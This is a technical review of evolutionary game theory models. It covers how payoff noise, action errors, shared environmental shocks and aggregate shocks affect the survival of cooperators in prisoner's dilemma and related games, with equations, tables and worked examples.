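In the 2026 model of Kim and colleagues, each site on a line has its own fixed quality, and these differences had almost no effect on the boundary between cooperators and defectors. They suggest this is because they drew each site's quality independently, which leaves no extended good or bad regions. They propose giving neighbouring sites similar qualities to see whether larger patches would move the boundary. In Perc and Szolnoki's model, however, similarity between neighbours removed most of the benefit of fixed differences.

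The models differ in what a fixed advantage does. In Kim and colleagues' model, a good site lowers its occupant's risk of dying. When an empty site has a player on each side, the two are equally likely to fill it, whatever their payoffs. A player on a good site lives longer but does not attract imitators, and on a line it has only two neighbours to influence. These limits probably explain why influential players did not emerge, though no simulation has isolated the cause.

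When Kim and colleagues redrew site quality at every time step, noise helped cooperators in a different way from Perc's payoff noise. A drop in quality raises the risk of death more than an equal rise lowers it, so noise increases the average death rate of both strategies. At the boundary between two clusters, the increase is larger for defectors. With an average quality of 0.9 and a cost of cooperation of 0.6, the paper's formula implies that noise of σ = 0.5 raises the death probability of a defector next to a cooperator from 29 to about 34 percent, and that of a cooperator with one neighbour of each type from 58 to about 61 percent. Noise also kills more players inside the clusters, which explains why the whole population dies out under a wider range of conditions.

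### Early help and later damage

Noise can harm cooperators in a public goods game on a lattice. *Dependence of evolutionary cooperation on the additive noise to the enhancement level* (2017) adds random variation to the multiplier applied to the common pot. When the average multiplier was low, a moderate amount of noise produced the most cooperation, as in Perc's prisoner's dilemma. When the average was high, noise only reduced cooperation.

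According to the paper, this happens because noise has different effects early and late in a run. At the start, cooperators and defectors are mixed together, and cooperators usually earn less than the defectors they support. Noise helps cooperators then because it raises the chance that players with low average payoffs survive. Later, the surviving cooperators have formed clusters and the defectors outside them earn less. Noise then gives defectors a better chance of spreading into the clusters and breaking them up.

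With a low multiplier, few cooperators would survive the early stage without noise, so the early help outweighs the later damage. Enough of them survive without noise when the multiplier is high, so noise only does harm. If this account is right, switching the noise off once clusters have formed should produce more cooperation than leaving it on, which would be simple to test.

Payoff noise helps cooperation at low multipliers. If the noise acted as an effective K, the survival thresholds that Szolnoki and colleagues found for groups of five imply that it would do harm there.

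One possible reason is that this noise grows with the number of cooperators in the group, whereas Perc's Gaussian noise was equally strong for everyone. The random part multiplies the contributions, so a group without cooperators has no noise, and the noise in each member's payoff is five times as large in a group with five cooperators as in a group with one. The two results also concern different quantities, since moderate noise can raise the share of cooperators without extending the range in which they survive.

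### Mistaken moves and noisy payoffs

Payoffs also become random when players act against their own strategies by mistake. Tanimoto (2016), in *Enhancement of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma with a coherence-resonance effect*, compared these action errors with random noise in the payoffs themselves. Both kinds of randomness substantially increased cooperation. Tanimoto explained the increase by dividing each run into an enduring period, in which defectors invade and the share of cooperators falls, and an expanding period, in which the surviving clusters grow.

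Ogasawara, Tanimoto and colleagues studied action errors in more detail in *Effect of agent's action error for evolution of cooperation*. They placed 10,000 players on a square lattice, each with eight neighbours. After every round, each player copied the strategy with the highest payoff among itself and its neighbours. Mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of 1, and mutual defection gave 0. The researchers varied the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator and the loss from being exploited, each from 0 to 1.

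An error rate of 1 percent had different effects in different games:

| Extra gain from exploiting | Loss from being exploited | Effect of 1 percent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | Less cooperation |
| 0 | 0.7 to 1 | More cooperation |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 or more | More cooperation |

In a typical run with a gain of 0.6 and no loss, clusters of cooperators survived the enduring period whether or not players made errors. As the clusters grew, errors turned some cooperators on their edges into defectors. Cracks then spread inwards and split the clusters, and many defectors remained in the gaps. This is much like the late damage in the public goods game. With no gain and a loss of 1, a few clusters survived, but they grew only when players made errors, expanding until everyone had the cooperative strategy.

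Larger error rates helped cooperators under a wider range of conditions. At an error rate of about 25 percent, cooperators often defected by mistake against defectors, which protected them from exploitation and helped them win back the gaps between clusters. At rates from 35 percent to just under 50 percent, cooperators took over even when the gain from exploiting them was between 0.7 and 1. At error rates of 15 percent or more, the outcome no longer depended on whether 5, 50 or 95 percent of players started as cooperators.

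Action errors add noise to payoffs and also reduce the average payoff difference between strategies. When the gain from exploiting equals the loss from being exploited, an error rate of 25 percent halves every expected payoff difference between a cooperator and a defector. If players copy the neighbour with the highest payoff, this halving has no effect by itself, because only the order of payoffs matters. The extra cooperation in those games must therefore come from the random variation that errors create.

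The share of players with the cooperative strategy also overstates how much they cooperate. If all players have that strategy but make errors 35 percent of the time, only 65 percent of their moves are cooperative. Defectors with the same error rate would cooperate in 35 percent of their moves. In games where the gain and the loss are equal, the average payoffs are therefore 0.65 and 0.35 per game. The spread of the cooperative strategy at this error rate raises the average payoff by 0.30, less than a third of the difference between full cooperation and full defection without errors.

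## What happens when the same shock hits everyone?

Common shocks, such as a drought that hits every farmer, do not average out in a large population. Stollmeier and Nagler had already studied shared shocks in *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs* (2018), which covers seasonal and random payoff changes in very large populations. In 2025, Wang, Su and colleagues, whose birth-death update appeared at the start, worked out how shared shocks change the replicator equation. They found that cooperators can survive the prisoner's dilemma in a large well-mixed population without a lattice or a supply of new cooperators, even when the shocks average zero.

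In their model, one random number ξ with mean 0 and variance 1 changes the whole payoff table. A draw of ξ = 1 changes the average payoff of cooperators by σ_C and that of defectors by σ_D, either of which can be negative. The standard deviation of the payoff gap between the two strategies is |σ_C − σ_D|. Each draw lasts for one birth-death update, in which one individual adopts the strategy of a role model.

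### The extra term in the replicator equation

Let Δ be the payoff of cooperators minus the payoff of defectors under the current draw. Fitness is exp(sΠ), so the role model is a cooperator with probability

p = x e^(sΔ) / (x e^(sΔ) + 1 − x).

The individual who adopts the role model's strategy was a cooperator with probability x. One update therefore changes the number of cooperators by p − x on average. Expanding this to second order in sΔ gives

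p − x ≈ x(1 − x)[sΔ + s²(½ − x)Δ²].

The next step is to average over the draws. The mean of Δ is π_C − π_D, the ordinary payoff difference, so noise has no effect on the first term. The mean of Δ² is (π_C − π_D)² + (σ_C − σ_D)². Under weak selection the first of these squares is too small to matter, but the second can be large if the shocks are large. The result is

dx/dt = s x(1 − x)[π_C − π_D + s(½ − x)(σ_C − σ_D)²],

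where one unit of time contains N updates. Wang and colleagues measure noise in units of 1/√s, which removes the s in front of the last term. Only the mean and variance of ξ enter the calculation, so a coin flip between +1 and −1 has the same effect as a normal distribution.

The shocks are random, but the equation contains no random term. Each update changes the share of cooperators by at most 1/N, so a noticeable change takes thousands of updates. Each update has its own draw, and over that many draws the population responds only to the average effect.

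That average effect favours whichever strategy is rarer. Suppose 10 percent of the population cooperates and sΔ is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The role model is a cooperator 23.2 percent of the time after a good draw and 3.9 percent after a bad one. The average is 13.6 percent, which is more than the cooperators' 10 percent share of the population. Cooperators gain more from a good draw than they lose from a bad one because their chance of being the role model is already low and cannot fall much further. Defectors have the same advantage when 90 percent of the population cooperates, and the gains and losses cancel when the population is evenly split.

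The extra term is zero when σ_C = σ_D. A shock that adds the same amount to every payoff multiplies everyone's fitness by the same factor, so it does not affect who becomes the role model. A shock to the benefit of meeting a cooperator does not affect this either, as long as cooperators and defectors receive that benefit equally. Separate draws for each player would also not produce the term if they all had the same variance, because in a large population they would raise the total fitness of both strategies by the same factor.

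### A prisoner's dilemma with shared shocks

Wang and colleagues illustrate the equation with an unusually tempting prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 8 | 0 |

They make the standard deviation of each payoff proportional to its size, so that it equals k/√s times the payoff. Without noise, cooperators earn 1 + 6x less than defectors. With noise, the equation becomes

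dx/dt = s x(1 − x)(1 + 6x)[k²(½ − x)(1 + 6x) − 1].

Cooperators spread when (½ − x)(1 + 6x) is greater than 1/k². This product is ½ when cooperators are very rare, rises to ⅔ when they make up one sixth of the population, and falls to zero when they make up half. There are therefore two thresholds, k = √(3/2) and k = √2:

| Relative noise k | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.22 | Everyone defects |
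| 1.22 to 1.41 | Everyone defects, or the strategies coexist, depending on the starting point |
| Above 1.41 | The strategies coexist |

At k = 1.3, for example, a population with fewer than about 5.5 percent cooperators loses them all, while one with more settles at 28 percent cooperators. At k = 2, any mixed population settles at 43 percent. More noise brings this share closer to half, but it can never exceed half in a prisoner's dilemma, because above half the shocks favour defectors too.

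The 43 percent figure is exact only for very weak selection. At s = 0.1, the shocks in this game are large enough that the neglected higher-order terms matter. Averaging the full expression for p over normally distributed draws gives a balance at about 38 percent.

In this game, a cooperator and a defector earn 7 between them, while two cooperators earn only 2. A population with 43 percent cooperators has an average payoff of about 1.9, nearly twice the payoff if everyone cooperated. With the standard payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the condition for cooperators to spread becomes (½ − x)(1 + x) > 1/k². Coexistence then starts at k = 1.41, and the starting point never matters. Setting k = 2 leads to 31 percent cooperators and an average payoff of about 1.8, compared with 1 if everyone defected and 3 if everyone cooperated.

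Wang and colleagues also solve the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. With proportional noise, cooperators settle at a share of

x = ½ − 1/(k²c)

when this is positive. The benefit b does not appear in the formula. An act that cost c and helped nobody would persist at the same level as cooperation. Common shocks in this model therefore preserve variety, and cooperation survives because it is the strategy that would otherwise disappear. This is very different from the lattice, where cooperators survive because they benefit one another.

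### How large and how brief are these shocks?

At s = 0.1, k = 1.41 means that the standard deviation of each payoff is about 4.5 times the payoff, so the reward of 8 for exploiting a cooperator has a standard deviation of about 36. The same random number, ξ, applies to all four payoffs, so each draw multiplies them all by 1 + 4.5ξ. If the draws follow a normal distribution, this factor is below zero 41 percent of the time. When it is, cooperating yields a higher payoff than defecting, whatever the other player does.

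Few real situations resemble this. Harvests and prices vary a great deal, but seldom enough to turn the gain from cheating into a loss four times out of ten. A population under these shocks alternates between a prisoner's dilemma and the opposite game, with the prisoner's dilemma a little more common.

The requirement is less extreme when defecting pays only slightly more. If a lone cooperator earns c less than the defectors around it, cooperators can increase from very low numbers when

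standard deviation of the payoff gap > √(2c/s).

With normally distributed draws, this condition holds for both weak and strong selection. At s = 0.1 and c = 1, it requires a standard deviation of 4.5, as in the example. At the temptation of 0.0065 that Perc used on the lattice, a standard deviation of 0.36 would be enough, or about a third of the payoff for mutual cooperation. Stronger selection also lowers the requirement, which falls to 1.4 at s = 1 and c = 1. Wang and colleagues leave the question of how often and how much payoffs change in real populations to empirical research.

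The shocks must also be very brief. In the paper, each draw lasts one "generation", meaning a single update in which at most one individual changes its strategy. In a simulated population of 20,000, the environment therefore changes 20,000 times in the time it takes for the average individual to be replaced once. A drought, by contrast, lasts long enough for many farmers to decide whether to imitate their neighbours.

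To examine longer shocks, Wang and colleagues give successive draws a correlation of 1 − ν, so that a shock fades over about 1/ν updates. They show that the results stay much the same if ν is far greater than 1/N. For N = 20,000, ν = 0.01 meets this condition, but the shocks last only about 100 updates, or 0.5% of one unit of time. The finding therefore holds when shocks fade much faster than the population is replaced.

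At the other extreme, the environment changes so slowly that the population reaches the equilibrium of one game before the next begins. With proportional noise in a prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is full defection while the factor multiplying the payoff table is positive and full cooperation while it is negative. The population therefore spends most of its time near one of these two states. It can keep switching between them only because the model immediately replaces the last member of a strategy that dies out. Shocks of intermediate length accumulate over generations and need a different analysis.

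### Seven possible outcomes

Without noise, a game with two strategies can have four patterns of stable outcomes. Shared shocks add three more:

| Stable outcomes | Possible without noise? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All defect | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma |
| All cooperate | Yes | A game in which cooperating always pays more |
| One mixture | Yes | Snowdrift game |
| All defect or all cooperate | Yes | Stag hunt |
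| All defect or a mixture | No | The game above at k = 1.3 |
| All cooperate or a mixture | No | The same game with the strategies' names exchanged |
| Two different mixtures | No | A coordination game with strong noise |

For the last pattern, Wang and colleagues use a game in which two players of the same type earn 2 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 1 and the defector earns 0. Without noise, populations that start below one third cooperators end up all defectors, and those that start above it end up all cooperators. At k = 2.5, noise makes both of these outcomes unstable. Populations that start below one third settle at about 17 percent cooperators, and those that start above it settle at about 66 percent. The dividing line stays at one third because both strategies have the same payoff there under every draw of the noise.

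An eighth pattern, in which all-defect, all-cooperate and a mixture are all stable, cannot occur. It would require the degree-five polynomial on the right-hand side of the equation for x to have a negative leading coefficient, but noise always makes that coefficient positive. The list of seven is complete whether or not the noise is proportional to the payoffs.

Shared shocks also keep populations away from the extremes when there are more than two strategies. In rock-paper-scissors with losses larger than wins, a population without noise spirals away from an equal mixture until almost everyone uses one strategy, then the next. Noise pushes the population back from these extremes, so the spiral ends in a cycle of constant size, though the equal mixture remains unstable. Stronger noise makes the cycle smaller, and strong enough noise also makes mixtures of only two strategies stable.

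Wang and colleagues compare their results to the storage effect in ecology, in which changing conditions let competing species coexist because no species always does best. But they note that changing conditions alone are not enough in their model, because the outcome also depends on how individuals update their strategies.

### Why the Fermi rule removes the effect

Under the Fermi rule, which compares two individuals at a time, the expected change in the number of cooperators is

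x(1 − x) tanh(sΔ/2).

This formula is symmetric. A draw that favours cooperators by some amount helps them exactly as much as the opposite draw harms them, so the second-order term is zero. The following numbers are for a population with 10 percent cooperators:

| Expected change in cooperators per update | sΔ = +1 | sΔ = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death update | +0.132 | −0.061 | +0.036 |
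| Fermi rule | +0.042 | −0.042 | 0 |

In the birth-death update, everyone competes at once to become the role model, and a good draw lets a few cooperators win that competition much more often. Under the Fermi rule, the small number of cooperators limits how often they meet defectors, equally in good and bad draws.

Symmetric noise still acts through higher-order terms, but these can only slow the decline of cooperation. In the tempting game at k = 1.41 and s = 0.1, the noise slows the decline of the last few cooperators by about 5 percent. Wang and colleagues simulated the coordination game with 20,000 individuals and found the same outcomes under the Fermi rule as without noise. They found the two mixtures under three other rules: the birth-death update; a death-birth rule, in which a random individual dies and the others compete to fill its place; and an imitation process, in which an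 individual chooses whom to copy from the whole population in proportion to fitness. These three rules give the same probabilities in a large population.

The three rules and the Fermi rule all lead to the ordinary replicator equation when selection is weak and payoffs are fixed. But they differ at second order, and large shocks make those differences visible. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, make a similar point without payoff noise. They compare a model of biological selection, a model of pairwise imitation and a learning algorithm, all of which approach the replicator equation as the time steps shrink. With steps of a fixed size, second-order effects can make these three behave very differently, even in simple two-strategy games.

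Other work on noisy payoffs confirms that the outcome depends on how players update their strategies. In *The Emergence of Rational Behavior in the Presence of Stochastic Perturbations*, Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2010) proved that when players use an exponential learning rule in a repeated game, dominated strategies eventually die out however strong the noise is. A strategy is dominated if another strategy always earns more. Defection always earns more than cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so cooperators would not survive under this learning rule.

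However, Choudhury and Aydinyan (2023), in *Stochastic replicator dynamics*, found that a dominated strategy can survive under pairwise imitation when individuals copy in proportion to payoff differences and each strategy has its own payoff shocks, provided the shocks vary enough. This copying rule is linear in the payoff difference, so it has no second-order term like the one in the birth-death update. The strategy must therefore survive for another reason, probably because random changes in strategy shares accumulate in a stochastic replicator equation, whereas they average out in the model of Wang and colleagues.

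### From payoffs to fitness

The term (½ − x)(σ_C − σ_D)² also depends on the exponential fitness function. Wang and colleagues separate two effects that this function combines, one of which comes from its shape. Fluctuations raise a strategy's average fitness if fitness rises more and more steeply with payoff, as the exponential does, and lower it if fitness levels off.

The other effect exists even if fitness is linear in payoff, 1 + sΠ, because an individual's chance of becoming the role model depends on its fitness relative to the population's average. A given payoff gap between two strategies is larger relative to that average, and so has more effect, when a bad draw lowers all payoffs than when a good draw raises them. This helps the strategy whose payoff fluctuates less, since it loses less in bad draws.

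With straight-line fitness and proportional noise, the equation becomes

dx/dt = s x(1 − x)(1 − k²π̄)(π_C − π_D),

where π̄ is the population's average payoff. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, π̄ is never below 1. If k is greater than 1, and s is small enough to keep fitness positive, the bracket with k² is negative at every mixture, and cooperators take over completely. In the game with payoffs of 1, −1, 8 and 0, however, a population of defectors earns nothing on average. Noise of any strength then leaves full defection stable. With exponential fitness, neither game would lead to full cooperation, and strong noise would make full defection unstable in both.

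A different fitness function can either strengthen the effect or prevent it from saving the last few cooperators. The average payoff matters in the straight-line model, where fitness depends on absolute payoffs. Adding a constant to all the average payoffs, while keeping the noise proportional, therefore changes the outcome. Under exponential fitness, only payoff differences matter, so the constant has no effect.

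Using several independent sources of noise changes much less. Suppose each of the four payoffs has its own random draw, which everyone in the population still shares. The extra term becomes

s(½ − x)[(σ_a² + σ_c²)x² + (σ_b² + σ_d²)(1 − x)²],

where σ_a and σ_b are the standard deviations of a cooperator's payoffs against a cooperator and a defector, and σ_c and σ_d are those of a defector. The expression in square brackets is again the variance of the payoff gap. Noise therefore still favours the rarer strategy, and in the tempting game at k = 2 the equation again gives about 43 percent cooperators. But disturbing all payoffs equally strongly no longer removes the effect, because independent draws do not cancel when one payoff is subtracted from another.

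### Fluctuating access to a shared resource

In the models so far, the average payoffs stay fixed. Chen, Guan and Wu (2026), in *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons*, applied the noise-corrected equation to a population that changes its own environment. Cooperators restore a shared resource and defectors deplete it. If n is the state of the resource, from 0 for depleted to 1 for abundant, then

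dn/dt = ε n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)],

where θ is the rate at which cooperators restore the resource relative to the rate at which defectors deplete it, and ε sets how quickly the resource changes. When the resource is abundant, defection pays more. When it is depleted, cooperation does. Defectors therefore spread in good times until the resource runs down, cooperators then spread and restore it, and the cycle begins again.

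The noise affects access to the resource but not its amount. Individuals receive payoffs as if the state were n + σξ, with a new draw of ξ for everyone at each update. Chen and colleagues cite several biological examples, including mussels and reef fish. The mussels fed on algae more slowly in fluctuating temperatures than at a constant one. A reef fish's chance of entering a trap varied with water temperature, even when the number of fish nearby was the same.

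The resource can be steady only when the share of cooperators is 1/(1 + θ), which noise does not change. What noise can change is whether the population settles there or keeps cycling. To find out, Chen and colleagues calculated how the equilibrium responds to small disturbances. Let A be the change in the payoff advantage of cooperating as the resource goes from depleted to abundant, when the other player cooperates, and let B be the same change when the other player defects. For games in which the equilibrium is a centre of oscillation, more noise makes it more stable if

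(A + θB)[(3 − θ)A + (3θ − 1)B] > 0.

When θ = 1, the left-hand side is 2(A + B)², so the condition holds for any such payoffs, and the equilibrium has equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Shared shocks favour the rarer strategy, so they push the population back towards the equilibrium from either side. If the abundant state is a prisoner's dilemma and the depleted state is the same game with the two strategies' payoffs swapped, the condition also holds for every θ between ⅓ and 3. Outside that range, whether it holds depends on the payoffs.

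The noise-free equations have endless cycles when the abundant state has the standard payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and the depleted state has the exchanged payoffs. The size of these cycles depends on the starting point. Any amount of noise makes small cycles shrink. At σ = 0.2, s = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and θ = 1, each cycle near the equilibrium is about 14 percent smaller than the one before. In a donation game with a cost of 4, the same noise makes each cycle almost half as large as the last.

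These effects appear with much weaker shocks than are needed to rescue cooperators in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. At σ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the payoffs is 0.2 or 0.4, in a game with payoffs up to 5. The changing resource already gives each strategy the advantage for part of the cycle, so the noise does not have to overcome a constant advantage for defectors.

Steadier dynamics do not mean more cooperation on average. The equation for the resource implies

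d/dt ln[n/(1 − n)] = ε[(1 + θ)x − 1].

Over a cycle that returns to its starting point, the left-hand side adds up to zero, so the average share of cooperators must be 1/(1 + θ), the same as at equilibrium. Noise removes the periods of severe depletion but does not raise the average share of cooperators.

In a third game, which is harder to stabilise, Chen and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual defection in the abundant state from 1 to 2. Without noise, the swings then grow until the population and the resource move from one extreme to another, staying close to each for a long time. By their formula, the equilibrium becomes stable when σ exceeds about 0.68 for θ = 1 and s = 0.1. At θ = 2, cycles of constant size appear below the threshold. These cycles are smaller at higher noise levels and vanish at σ = 0.75. At θ = 0.9, no such stable cycles appear, and the equilibrium becomes stable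 at about σ = 0.67.

A σ of 0.68 is hard to interpret as variation in access. The equilibrium n is about 0.43, so nearly half of all normally distributed draws put effective access below 0 or above 1. Chen and colleagues allow such values to represent extreme fluctuations. If access had to stay between 0 (fully depleted) and 1 (fully abundant), its standard deviation around 0.43 could not exceed 0.49, so no fluctuation within those limits could stabilise this game at s = 0.1. Stronger selection lowers the threshold, which would fall to 0.49 at an s of about 0.19.

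Simulations with 40,000 individuals, again at s = 0.1 and θ = 1, tested these predictions. As the noise increased, the swings in both cooperation and the resource became smaller in all three games. For the third game, 200,000 short experiments at each noise level measured how the population responds to small changes in the share of cooperators. Close to the predicted threshold, the response changed from amplifying disturbances to damping them. Demographic noise prevented the simulations from distinguishing growing swings from stable cycles. Whenever a strategy died out, the simulations reintroduced a single individual playing it, which let the population recover from extremes that would otherwise have been permanent.

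Chen and colleagues describe the birth-death update as a ratchet that turns unbiased noise into a biased change. Suppose the population in the third game has 80 percent cooperators, the resource level is one at which both strategies earn the same on average, and σ = 0.9. A draw of one standard deviation then makes the role model a cooperator with a probability of 84.9 or 74.0 percent, depending on its direction. The average is 79.4 percent, slightly below 80, and because this difference recurs at every update, it gradually brings the population back towards half cooperators. Under the Fermi rule, the two draws would cancel, and the noise would no longer damp small cycles.

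## What happens when good and bad periods add up over generations?

In Wang and colleagues' model, each shock lasted one update and barely moved the population. A drought that lasts a whole generation can change a strategy's numbers by a large factor, and the next generation starts from what is left. Total growth over several generations is therefore the product of the growth factors in each generation, and the strategy with the higher arithmetic mean growth can fall behind.

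Suppose cooperators multiply by 1.1 in every generation, while defectors multiply by 1.6 in good generations and by 0.7 in bad ones:

| | Good generation | Bad generation | Average | Both generations together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators** | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | 1.10 | × 1.21 |
| **Defectors** | × 1.6 | × 0.7 | 1.15 | × 1.12 |

If good and bad generations alternate and the population starts evenly split, cooperators make up 68 percent of it after 20 generations and 98 percent after 100.

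The strategy with the higher geometric mean growth factor wins this contest. The geometric mean is the T-th root of the product of the growth factors over T generations, and it is 1.10 for the cooperators and 1.058 for the defectors. For small fluctuations, *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs* gives the approximation μ − σ²/(2μ), where μ is the ordinary average and σ the standard deviation. For the defectors, this formula gives 1.062.

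Average shares can be misleading because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. While defectors are rare, their share grows by 4.5 percent per generation when averaged over good and bad generations, but one good and one bad generation together lower it by 7 percent. If good and bad generations come at random, defectors dwindle in nearly every population, but a few populations with long runs of good generations for defectors keep the average across populations rising.

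### Aggregate shocks

Imhof (2005), in *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics*, credits Dean Foster and Peyton Young with the first continuous-time replicator model with random noise, in 1990. They wanted to know where a population with several stable states ends up. Persistent small shocks will eventually carry it out of any of them, so in the long run it may spend almost all its time near one state, wherever it began. Foster and Young argued that the usual test of evolutionary stability, which covers only the neighbourhood of a state, was not quite suited to this question.

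In 1992, Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris changed the model by applying the noise to the growth in the number of individuals using each strategy. These shocks are called aggregate because each one affects everyone who uses the strategy. *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* cites the example of squirrels that store many nuts. They are more likely to survive a long winter but expose themselves more to predators, so the length of the winter determines whether storing more or fewer nuts works better across the whole population.

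Aggregate shocks cannot bring back a lost strategy, whereas the additive noise of Traulsen and colleagues can. Imhof proved that in a coordination game with weak enough noise, the population converges to a single strategy with probability 1. Which strategy that is depends on the starting point and the early shocks, so the noise does not select one equilibrium in the way Foster and Young had in mind.

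The effect of the shocks on growth follows from a short calculation. Let n_C be the number of cooperators and σ_C the strength of their shocks. Over a short time Δt,

n_C → n_C [1 + π_C Δt + σ_C √Δt ξ_C],

where ξ_C is a standard normal draw. For small u, ln(1 + u) is close to u − u²/2, and the average of u² is close to σ_C²Δt. The logarithm of n_C therefore grows at an average rate of π_C − σ_C²/2. Defectors have the same formula with their own payoff and variance. Since n_C/n_D equals x/(1 − x), subtracting one rate from the other gives

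average change in ln[x/(1 − x)] per unit of time = π_C − π_D − (σ_C² − σ_D²)/2.

Each strategy pays a penalty of half its variance, as it did in the approximation for the geometric mean.

Hofbauer and Imhof (2009), in *Time averages, recurrence and transience in the stochastic replicator dynamics*, built a general method on this penalty by subtracting half the variance of each strategy from its payoffs and studying the resulting "modified game". A strategy that always earns less than another in the modified game dies out with probability 1. A population that uses only one strategy is stable if that strategy is the strict best reply to itself in the modified game. It can attract other populations only if the strategy is at least a best reply to itself there.

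The shocks keep the population from coming to rest at a mixture, but it can stay close to one. Fudenberg and Harris showed this for weak noise in the Hawk-Dove game, the biologists' name for the snowdrift game. *Robust permanence and impermanence for stochastic replicator dynamics* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2008) extended the result to games with more strategies, including some in which the mixture cycles instead of settling.

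The penalty depends on what "average growth" means. In the calculation above, π_C is the rate at which the expected number of cooperators grows. Under the Stratonovich convention, another mathematical treatment of noise, π_C is the average growth rate of the logarithm of their number, which already includes the penalty. Hofbauer and Imhof show that the modified game is then the same as the original. Anyone who applies the model to real data has to know which average the data give.

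### A prisoner's dilemma with unequal variances

Cooperators gain ground on defectors when

σ_D² − σ_C² > 2(π_D − π_C),

that is, when the defectors' variance exceeds theirs by more than twice the payoff advantage of defecting. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, read as growth rates, this advantage is 1 + x. It rises from 1 when cooperators are rare to 2 when they are common, which gives three cases:

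| Defectors' variance minus cooperators' variance | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Cooperators die out |
| Between 2 and 4 | Both strategies persist |
| Above 4 | Defectors die out |

Imhof had proved in 2005 that defectors can die out in this way. He also proved that full defection is stable in this game if σ_D² is below 1. In the modified game, this condition relaxes to σ_D² − σ_C² < 2.

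In the middle case, the time average of x is (σ_D² − σ_C²)/2 − 1. Variances of 0.5 for cooperators and 3.5 for defectors give an average of 50 percent cooperators, but the population is seldom near an even split. Hofbauer and Imhof's distribution implies that cooperators make up less than 10 percent of the population 31 percent of the time, and more than 90 percent another 31 percent of the time. In a finite population, one of the two strategies would eventually die out during such a swing.

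If both strategies have the same variance, the penalties cancel and cooperators lose. If each variance is 1 and the population starts evenly split, Imhof's bound implies a less than 0.8 percent chance that cooperators still make up more than 1 percent of the population after 20 units of time.

Cooperators win because their growth is steadier than that of defectors. Imhof called their victory reasonable because a population of cooperators earns more than a population of defectors, but that difference plays no part in the result. When cooperation is the riskier choice, noise makes it go extinct faster. To explain real cooperation this way, one would have to show that defecting makes growth much more variable.

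The required difference in variability depends on the intensity of selection. If growth is s times the payoff, the difference in variances must exceed 2/s times the payoff advantage. When cooperators' payoffs do not vary, this is the same threshold that Wang and colleagues' equation gives for rare cooperators. In their model, however, it does not matter which strategy causes the payoff gap to vary.

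The penalty also appears in finite populations. In *The Impact of Environmental Fluctuations on Evolutionary Fitness Functions*, Melbinger and Vergassola (2015) modelled competition between a fast-growing type with a variable birth rate and a slower, steady one. Starting from equal numbers, the faster type was more likely than the slower one to take over only if its growth advantage exceeded about half the variance in its birth rate. With an advantage of 0.5, the break-even standard deviation is 1. Individuals are born and die gradually, as in the birth-death update, but the shocks to the birth rate are strong enough to add up and noticeably change each type's share of the population.

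### Noise in what players observe

Aggregate shocks change how many individuals use a strategy. If noise affects only what players know about their payoffs, the variance penalty can disappear.

The learners that Mertikopoulos and Moustakas studied keep a running total of each strategy's noisy payoffs and choose each strategy with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total. The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities therefore equals the difference between the two totals. Noise enters this difference directly and averages zero, so the drift is the payoff difference, π_C − π_D. Over a time t, the payoff difference adds up in proportion to t and the noise only in proportion to √t, so dominated strategies die out at any noise level.

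In *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*, Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014) proved the same result for a broad family of rules based on cumulative scores. The result holds even if the noise is correlated across strategies or depends on the current state of play, and dominated strategies disappear roughly as fast as they would without noise.

Imitators who react to current payoffs behave differently. In *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*, each strategy has its own shocks, which enter the replicator equation for the shares. Converting that equation into logarithms gives an average drift of

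π_C − π_D − (½ − x)(σ_C² + σ_D²).

The noise term disadvantages whichever strategy is rarer, whereas the shared shocks of Wang and colleagues favour it. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation becomes stable when the two variances sum to more than 4, and full defection is also stable. Cooperators can then take over by luck, but their average share can only fall, so their chance of taking over is always smaller than their initial share. This effect probably also explains why Choudhury and Aydinyan found that dominated strategies can survive under imitation.

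If imitators compare payoffs accumulated over the whole history of the game, the noise averages out and dominated strategies die out, however strong the noise is.

### Replacing everyone at once

With exponential fitness, the birth-death update allowed common shocks to rescue cooperators. The same fitness function has no such effect if each draw lasts a full generation and the next generation replaces everyone at once. The ratio of cooperators to defectors then changes according to

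x′/(1 − x′) = e^(sΔ) x/(1 − x),

where x′ is the new share of cooperators and Δ is the payoff of cooperators minus that of defectors under the current draw. Taking logarithms shows that ln[x/(1 − x)] changes by exactly sΔ. Noise with zero mean drops out of the average and leaves s(π_C − π_D), which is always negative in a prisoner's dilemma. With independent draws of finite variance, cooperators therefore die out with probability 1, however large the shocks are.

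In the earlier example with 10 percent cooperators, where sΔ was either +1 or −1, gradual replacement raised the cooperators' share on average. If the whole population is replaced each generation, a good draw raises the share to 23.2 percent, but a bad draw in the next generation returns it to exactly 10 percent.

A short calculation covers the cases in between. Let each draw replace a fraction φ of the population. While cooperators are rare, their share is multiplied by 1 − φ + φe^(sΔ). For small sΔ, the average of the logarithm of this factor is approximately

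φs(π_C − π_D) + ½φ(1 − φ)s²Var(Δ).

The second term is the help from noise. As φ approaches zero, it matches the extra term in the noise-corrected replicator equation for rare cooperators, and at φ = 1 it vanishes. For draws of +1 and −1, the full expression gives these growth figures:

| Fraction replaced under each draw | Growth of rare cooperators in the time it takes to replace the population once |
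|---|---|
| Very small | 72% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 100% | 0% |

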